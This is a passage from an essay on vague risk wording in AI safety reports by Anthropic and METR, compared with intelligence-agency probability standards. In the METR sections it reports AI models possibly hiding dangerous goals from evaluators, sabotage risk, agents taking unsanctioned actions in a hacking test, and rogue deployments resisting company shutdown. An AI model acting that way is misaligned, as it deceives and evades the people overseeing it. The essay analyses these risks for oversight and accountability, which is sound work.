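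Some information is too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of the weapon-making steps a model can't yet help with would show attackers where to look for help elsewhere, and the failure rate of a particular filter might show them how to get past it. This justifies leaving out test questions and many details of safeguards, but not replacing an overall probability with "very low", because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from "2%". SB 53 lets developers openly redact details to protect public safety or their trade secrets, among other reasons. As far as those concerns permit, developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years.

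Immature methods are a better explanation. Anthropic set a numerical cutoff for its CoBench research test but used words for sabotage, where it had much less to measure. Still, a developer with poor methods can give an estimate and say that it has little confidence in it, and it can define what it means by "low" without running new tests.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that sell AI also help to design and promote the tests of it, and they call the slippery language around these tests "a marketing feature, not a bug". One of their examples is the news that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, which suggests that it can do a lawyer's job. A company gains in marketing if readers take a test to show more than it does, but in a safety report it may gain by stressing how little a high score shows. That is a good reason for suspicion,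 but Abdu and Jacobs infer the motive from what companies stand to gain, and the same behaviour could arise because different teams write for different readers.

Haste could explain a lot of missing detail. It takes much longer to arrive at "2%" than "very low", because developers have to collect estimates from staff, resolve their disagreements and agree in advance on how to interpret a test. If haste were the whole explanation, reports written on a slower schedule should be more precise than system cards, which developers have to finish in time for a release. Anthropic explains its reasoning at much greater length in its periodic risk reports, but its final ratings there are no more precise.

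### What insiders have said

There is little direct evidence of motive. None of the insiders discussed here says that a developer chose vague wording to avoid being proved wrong.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He then resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that it relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account supports haste as an explanation for weak reports, but his reported criticisms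 are about the company's culture, not how it worded its conclusions.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to the company's products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). A company with those priorities might well prefer reports that don't get in the way of a launch, but Leike's criticism doesn't show that OpenAI wrote its reports for that purpose.

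Karnofsky comes closest to describing the incentive in the payoff table. Many people objected when Anthropic replaced its firm commitments in February 2026. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. Karnofsky writes that if he had believed such revisions were dishonourable, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy from the start. He also thinks it is bad to make people afraid of admitting mistakes.

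Karnofsky is talking about promises, and a company can choose whether to keep a promise but not whether a forecast comes true. Still, an author would draw much the same lesson. If readers punish people more for revising a clear statement than for never making one, careful people will make fewer clear statements, even if they have nothing to hide. Karnofsky was also defending a decision he had led, so his testimony may make the old commitments look worse than they were.

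Earlier drafts would be much better evidence than anyone's recollections. If a draft said "3%" and somebody changed it to "very low" after a lawyer or press officer objected, neither uncertainty nor haste could easily explain the change. If the drafts never contained a number, it would matter whether anyone had asked for one.

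## Do outside evaluators commit themselves more than developers?

METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, commits itself more than Anthropic does, but mostly by saying plainly when a report's evidence does not support its conclusion. When METR describes the risk itself, it usually borrows the developer's words, and not always carefully. Its October 2025 review calls the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic later considered the difference between those ratings important enough to explain to its readers.

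### The terms outsiders work under

Donors fund METR, while AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions therefore can't cut off METR's income, but can refuse to take part next time.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. It also tests models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The deepest access so far led to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November.

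| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Unredacted drafts, written answers and an interview with one employee | Could review it before publication; changed nothing |
| March 2026 review | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto it; METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 review | A nonpublic supplement, including the questions from a staff survey | Could redact or veto it; redacted nothing |
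| September 2026 test of Opus 5.5 | Access to the model for 10 business days, with no payment | Could review and edit it; METR signed off on the final wording |
| November 2026 assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact nonpublic information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic hardly used its powers over the three reviews, but a reviewer may write differently for a reader who holds a veto. METR acknowledged a related pressure in its May 2026 report on four companies, saying that its work relies on strong working relationships with them and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the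 relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But they can still choose which ones to invite.

The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, since it can't study unreleased models without the developer's help.

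### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes by which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, and agreed or mostly agreed with three more general claims about the model. METR also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion, which was in effect a request for falsification conditions. It asked for more scorable judgments too, in the form of predictions about how Anthropic's models would perform.

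METR got its best result that autumn by asking narrow questions. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or reject, and asked that Anthropic's employees be able to see the answers, which would let anyone who knew better object. One item concerned how much training had rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

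Nobody could have corrected "very low" in that way. Outsiders still can't read the checklist answers, though, because METR was unable to publish them. METR had interviewed only one employee to check the answers by the time it finished.

By March 2026 METR had more doubts. It again accepted Anthropic's rating, "very low but not negligible". However, it fully agreed on only five of the eight routes to catastrophe in the new report and "mostly" agreed on the other three. It marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. Much of Anthropic's argument depended on that claim.

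Several of METR's objections in March were about falsifiability. METR said Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion that the model lacked dangerous goals, and had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which capabilities sabotage would require, "ideally with falsifiable claims that can be tested", and dropped this last objection after Anthropic revised the report. So an outsider can get a developer to commit itself further, at least when the developer is willing to revise.

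METR publishes separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and recommends reading the review of the original. This is better than its practice in October 2025, when it published only a review of the final version. An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, according to a footnote, and the published version lists nine and three. Readers can't see most of what Anthropic fixed.

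The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software and tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it even if they had put the chance at 49%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

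Five of the 16 first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only with the worried employees might have biased the result, although it had no reason to believe the pressure was strong. It also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "nobody" was inaccurate.

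METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely on the report's evidence alone. METR (2026), the summary of its original review, gives two reasons for accepting the rating anyway. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release.

### What can readers check in the reviews?

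| METR's judgment | How somebody could check it |
|---|---|
| The sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible" (March) | No result would settle it, because METR gives the words no range either |
| All five employees changed their answers after the follow-up (March) | Ask the five; by May, METR had learned that one had not answered directly |
| The survey can't establish that the risk is "very low" (May) | Read the answer options |
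| Opus 4.6 can't automate research in key fields (May) | A credible demonstration would refute it |

METR's criticism of the survey is the easiest of these to check, because it concerns an argument rather than a future event. A reader who knows that "unlikely" meant anything below 50% can see that fifteen such answers do not support a conclusion of "very low". Outside reviewers can make many such judgments, and readers can check them without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

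The corrections also concerned details. METR's March statement about the five employees was wrong, and METR corrected it in its next review. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, the test behind one of its most precise conditions, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that score but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

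The outside evaluators' verdicts on overall risk are no easier to check than Anthropic's. METR advised Anthropic to offer its staff a "below 1%" option, but in the same review it described risk as "very low" without saying whether that meant below 1%. An official who reads that both Anthropic and METR consider a risk very low can't tell whether they mean the same level of risk.

METR's labels can also make a report look better supported than it is. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion. In May, METR had evidence from elsewhere for the conclusion, so it called no issue critical, and the table shows "Agree" beside the overall rating. METR says it would probably have called some issues critical without that evidence. A separate grade for whether the report proves its own conclusion would have prevented that impression,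 though METR does say in its summary that the report's evidence was inadequate.

Much of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. Anyone deciding in February whether to rely on the report lacked the months of public experience that came later. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had already assessed the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's eventual agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the February rating was justified when Anthropic made it.

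### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a better chance of being independent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of nonpublic information. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which nonpublic facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

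The companies did have other ways to influence the report. Until a company approved the use of its nonpublic information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it removed a number of interesting supporting details without noting each one.

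Letting companies leave an evaluation silently can make an industry look safer, even if nobody edits the assessments. Suppose that a third of companies would receive a seriously bad assessment, and that half of those leave before publication. Of every six companies, one leaves, and one of the remaining five has a bad assessment. Readers would see a rate of 20% when the true rate was 33%. There is no evidence that any company left METR's exercise, but under METR's terms, readers would not necessarily have known if one had.

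METR's main conclusion was that the companies' AI agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The first part excludes very little. The second part is much stronger because it is a flat denial that a demonstration could refute, although people might argue about what counts as "highly" robust.

In its later *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, METR restated the conclusion more specifically, saying that the agents could not have made a deployment robust to a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. This is easier to test than "highly robust", because a company could stage a drill. The forecast also became firmer. METR originally "expect[s]" robustness to increase substantially, whereas the later report says more robust deployments "will become substantially more plausible".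 METR describes the project as "bounding risk without the caveats needed by previous projects", but gives no number for that bound.

A number would matter because "plausibly" can cover probabilities that call for different responses. A company might reasonably keep its existing controls if the chance of a small rogue deployment were 0.01% a year, but pay for much better ones if it were 1%. METR considers means, motive and opportunity separately, which shows how wide the range could be. If each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.1%, and many people would call both situations plausible.

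METR had seen unpublished evidence from four companies, so its guess would probably have been better than its readers', even though nobody has the data for a precise estimate. It could have given a range of 0.1% to 10% and explained which observations would move the estimate within that range.

### Findings without a verdict

Outside evaluators can avoid giving an empty verdict by not giving a verdict at all. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties. It focused on whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access.

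It makes sense to limit a judgment that rests on two weeks of access. But METR's summary appears in the developer's system card, where a hurried reader may assume that METR also checked the developer's conclusion about the threshold. METR's summaries are also cautious within their limited scope. METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These observations dated from 23 September, and METR published them on 9 November, after it had completed a much deeper study.

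Britain's AI Security Institute instead counted the runs of its hacking test in which agents took unsanctioned action. This commits the institute to a result that a repeat of the test could contradict. But readers have to work out what the count implies about danger outside the test, which is hard even for specialists. An official deciding on a release may therefore get a clear finding from one evaluator and a vague verdict from another, without anyone giving a probability that connects the two.

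*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a reason why outsiders so rarely go further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and because the science of loss-of-control risk is still young. Her argument explains METR's reviews well, since an outsider who is asked whether "very low" is correct can reject the reasoning or repeat the phrase, but can't verify it. It explains METR's own assessments less well, because there METR chooses which claims to make.

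### A numerical estimate with most of its evidence removed

METR's November assessment shows that an outside evaluator can answer a difficult question with numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about 15 times and took no payment. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

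Much of the public case comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Readers can argue about these explanations because METR published the conflicting figures.

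The estimate is still less exact than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, but saying that one wouldn't be surprised by either figure doesn't specify how often such a range should contain the true value. The forecaster could have meant 50% of the time or 95%.

Even so, readers can use the numbers to notice mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the gain. If Greenblatt was forecasting the same quantity, his forecast was probably much too low. Nobody could have measured the gap if he had written "modest" and METR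 had written "substantial".

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access might reach a different estimate. Comparing the two estimates would be a better test than asking the public to judge from the unredacted evidence.

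METR became vaguer again when it had to compare the evidence with a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, and said it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra was more definite, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

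The two judgments don't necessarily conflict, since the review is about July and Cotra was writing in November. METR could have made them easy to compare by giving one probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July and another that it had done so by the end of October. If those had been 30% and 60%, for example, readers would have known how much the autumn's evidence had changed METR's view, and Anthropic would have had a specific claim to dispute.

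## What rules did intelligence agencies adopt against vague judgments, and did they work?

METR and Anthropic can both call a risk "very low" without knowing whether they mean the same thing. American intelligence officials discovered in 1951 that they had this problem too. That March, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, and their figures ran from 20% to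 80%.

The board members in this story weren't dodging blame, because they had agreed on a text without noticing that they disagreed about the danger. Similarly, a team that approves "very low" in an AI evaluation report may include people who mean 0.01% and people who mean 5%, so a vague phrase is not by itself evidence of evasion. But Kent also found evasion. He wrote that analysts who face a difficult estimate often look for an expression that sounds definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

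### Kent's attempt to define the words

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, tried to assign numbers to the words. They began with 11 phrases but found the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. Their second chart had five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5).

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers, as in "serious possibility". Under this rule, a developer could write that it can't rule out a dangerous capability only if it has no estimate of the odds. Kent warned that readers would stop paying attention if analysts called too many unimportant things possible. Readers could also start ignoring a developer's statement that it can't rule out a dangerous capability if it said so about every new model.

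Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and said that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Kent admitted they were right about the readers. He also wondered who would dare tell the head of the CIA, during the final review of an estimate, that a phrase the director had just added was not allowed. He gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary, and according to the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

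### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

In October 2002, another National Intelligence Estimate wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It also gave confidence levels without explaining them, according to an internal National Intelligence University paper (2024, written about 2019). After this error and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required reviews of analysts' work, including how they expressed uncertainty. The agencies' standards for analysis grew from four to eight in 2007 and to nine in 2015, according to another National Intelligence University paper.

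The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, lists the nine standards in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and why they are uncertain |
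| 3. Assumptions | Separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes |
| 5. Relevance | Address what matters to the reader and what the findings imply |
| 6. Argument | Put a clear main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| 7. Change | Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it doesn't |
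| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments they can, as clearly and precisely as possible |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps and other images where they help |

Under the accuracy standard, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They should reduce ambiguity by addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, which correspond to three of the six parts of a checkable judgment (the probability, the deadline and the event). Analysts should also name indicators that would change their judgments, which is close to stating what would falsify them. But the directive calls for these indicators only "as appropriate", so an analyst can easily leave them out.

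### The American and British probability scales

The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood. Analysts who mix the sets must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the country's analysts, has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

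| American terms | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
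| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales differ enough to cause misunderstandings. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Adjacent ranges on the American scale share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale avoids this by leaving gaps between ranges, but one gap includes 50%, so the scale has no term for exactly even odds.

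PHIA says British analysts use words because numbers could make a judgment look too precise when it doesn't rest on quantitative data. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) rejects this kind of argument, since analysts who mean anything from one in ten to seven in ten can say so. The yardstick partly answers that objection because each term stands for a range, but an analyst who wants a narrower or wider range has to explain it separately.

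### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

American intelligence analysts may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Robert Cardillo, then a senior official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, issued guidance on this in 2013 after senior readers complained that such statements were confusing. In the National Intelligence University's invented example of the approved form, an analyst writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then uses a new sentence to say that confidence in this judgment is moderate and explain why.

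The rule did not end the confusion. The directive doesn't define the confidence levels, and the agencies disagreed about how to choose one. All of them gave source quality the most weight, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The university's paper notes that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. An analyst can follow the rule by always writing "moderate", even though this tells the reader almost nothing. Under PHIA's more specific guidance, British analysts rate their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

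Likelihood and confidence are also partly linked. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade tomorrow and then express low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. The same problem applies to "almost no chance", which means near-certainty that something won't happen. An analyst with few sources can still say this about an invasion tomorrow, because invasions are rare. A developer has no comparable history for a new kind of AI model. If it rates a catastrophe as extremely improbable but admits substantial uncertainty, it should explain why the low estimate is credible.

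### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian office is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers reports that 15 analysts in the office's Middle East and Africa division wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions, the analysts attached a number to each forecast, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely", but the finished reports contained only the words.

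Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16% of these forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to convert to a number. Two outside experts then coded what had happened, and about 20% of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome. Even in an office that made a habit of using numbers, only about two thirds of the forecasts had both a number and a clear outcome. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained.

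These forecasts were very accurate, with 94% on the correct side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. Leaving out the vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, but when Mandel and Barnes counted each of these as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097.

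The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. When Mandel and Barnes changed 75% to 90%, 90% to 100% and 10% to zero, the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The correction was for one office's ordinary forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes advised other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying it. Changing 10% to zero would be reckless if the event were a catastrophe.

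*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) suggests that the questions may have been easy. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and over half received a nearly perfect score. The experts who sorted the questions into easier and harder ones already knew the answers. The Brier score also treats a missed disaster and a false alarm as equally bad, though the public would be unlikely to praise analysts whose only mistake was missing a world war. These are strong objections to using the Canadian score to measure how well analysts foresee rare disasters, but they matter less for the study's more basic finding that a working intelligence office can score its own forecasts.

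In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) graded 2,013 forecasts after converting the verbal probabilities to numbers. They again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but underconfident.

### Grading reports that contain no numbers

Researchers can sometimes grade a report that contains no probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, tried this on ten reports. Eight came from the private firms Stratfor and Jane's, and two were the published conclusions of US National Intelligence Estimates on Iraq and terrorism. Reviewers read each report and wrote down the probability it seemed to give each event. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether the events had happened.

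The reports' wording was informative. When reviewers inferred a probability of about 80% from it, the event happened 28 times out of 34. When they inferred about 60%, it happened 7 times out of 15. If reviewers infer very different probabilities from the same sentence, Lehner and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence that the sentence was largely meaningless. It would be easy to apply this test to system cards by asking ten informed readers what probability they think "very low but not negligible" gives to a defined event.

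However, the readers' own opinions may affect the results. A later comparison of US intelligence reports with the agencies' internal prediction market also asked people to infer probabilities from the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that comparison, notes that the inferred probabilities closely tracked the readers' personal forecasts. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as the reports' accuracy.

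### Do analysts follow the directive, and does it help?

Directive 203 did not apply to the Canadian office, and both of the US estimates that Lehner and colleagues graded came before it, so neither study can show that the directive improved anything.

Reviewers grade American reports against the directive's standards, but reliable grading is difficult. In *Better Together*, 15 raters used criteria based on the directive to assess 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters were much more reliable. The paper recommends at least three raters per report. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) found little research on whether the official scale gives consistent results.

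Even a perfectly reliable grade might not measure accuracy. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) points out that the directive assumes good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The agencies could test this plausible assumption by comparing analysts' grades for reasoning with their forecasting records. Instead, as the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes, analysts are often more accountable for following procedures than for being right.

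Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, criticize the agencies for adopting methods to improve judgment because they seemed sensible, without testing whether they worked. They worry that constant warnings about overconfidence simply make analysts more timid. The underconfidence found in the Canadian results is consistent with this worry, but the results don't show that warnings caused it. AI developers could make the same mistake if they responded to criticism by adding caveats to every conclusion without testing whether the caveats made the reports more accurate.

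### Swinging between misses and false alarms

Critics blamed the agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that weren't there. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this "accountability ping-pong". They argue that an agency's easiest response is to require less evidence for a warning after a miss and more after a false alarm. Neither change makes it better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

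They illustrate this with analysts who try to tell unstable governments from stable ones. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose the analysts score each government for signs of instability. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for stable governments and 1 for unstable ones.

| When the agency gives a warning | Unstable governments it warns about | Stable governments it warns about |
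|---|---|---|
| Score above 0 (after criticism for a miss) | 84% | 50% |
| Score above 1 (after criticism for a false alarm) | 50% | 16% |
| Score above 1, with better analysis that raises the unstable average to 2 | 84% | 16% |

Blame can push the agency back and forth between the first two policies, but only better analysis reduces both kinds of error. Without scores, neither the agency nor its critics can tell whether its analysis has improved or it has only switched policies. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much American agencies could improve.

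They also think blame encourages vagueness. Critics who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was and to judge a decision by its result. A rational agency therefore tells readers what it honestly can, but hedges heavily and makes its estimates as hard to disprove as readers will tolerate. Like the developer in the invented payoff table, it protects itself by giving critics less to quote.

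The Canadian evidence supports only part of this argument. The analysts were more timid about important subjects, where mistakes would presumably bring more blame. But they made few forecasts near 50%, and they should have made many if they had mainly wanted to protect themselves. Mandel and Barnes suggest that these analysts may have been more accurate because they had to defend their work to sceptical managers and readers, and Tetlock and Mellers said in 2014 that such pressure can improve judgment. The harm probably comes from judging people by single outcomes rather than from accountability itself.

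Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score their probability estimates and elected officials to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They doubt that officials would want to make that decision. Taken literally, a politician's statement that even one missed radiological attack is unacceptable would mean accepting unlimited false alarms. AI regulators would face the same choice if they had to say how many harmless models they would delay to stop one dangerous one.

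AI developers may already be shifting their thresholds. After the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and Anthropic raised its misalignment rating. Both may have been good responses to new evidence, but neither company had published a series of scored forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether their judgment improved or they only became more cautious.

### Would these rules work for AI?

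Developers could adopt a published probability scale immediately, but some phrases they already use would imply surprisingly high probabilities on the intelligence scales. In August, Anthropic said that unknown pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" and that its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Under Directive 203, "very unlikely" means a 5–20% chance and "unlikely" means 20–45%. Anthropic presumably meant much smaller chances, but an official who moved from an intelligence agency to an AI safety post could easily misread these phrases.

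The scales also work badly for rare catastrophes. A yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 10% over ten years, and a yearly chance of 5% to about 40%, but American analysts would describe both yearly chances as "almost no chance". They have no term for anything below 1%, and the British "remote chance" covers everything from 5% down to one in a billion. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that British term could describe a 5% chance, which means 50,000 expected deaths, or a 0.001% chance, which means ten.

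An AI scale could continue downwards by factors of ten, with separate terms for 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1% and anything lower. Kent's trouble with 11 phrases is a reason for caution about adding terms. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.02% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.2% chance, but an author who can't choose between two ranges can name both.

The developer would also have to name the event. The intelligence scales measure only likelihood, whereas Anthropic's misalignment rating combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. "Low risk" could therefore mean a fairly likely small accident or a very unlikely catastrophe.

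Separating likelihood from confidence would have made Anthropic's August change easier to understand. When the company raised its misalignment rating to "low", readers couldn't tell how much the probability had risen and how much confidence had fallen. Defined probability terms alone might not have shown these changes. In the earlier invented example, doubt about covert capabilities raised the average risk from about 0.4% to 1.1%. A British analyst would call both figures a "remote chance", and an American analyst would have no term for 0.4%.

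Directive 203 also bars analysts from letting a policy preference influence their judgments. That is easier for them than for an AI developer, because analysts advise the people who make the decision, while a developer assesses a model it also wants to sell. ODNI has an independent ombuds who handles complaints about bias and political pressure. A developer could appoint someone similar, but that person would need protection from the executives who decide on releases.

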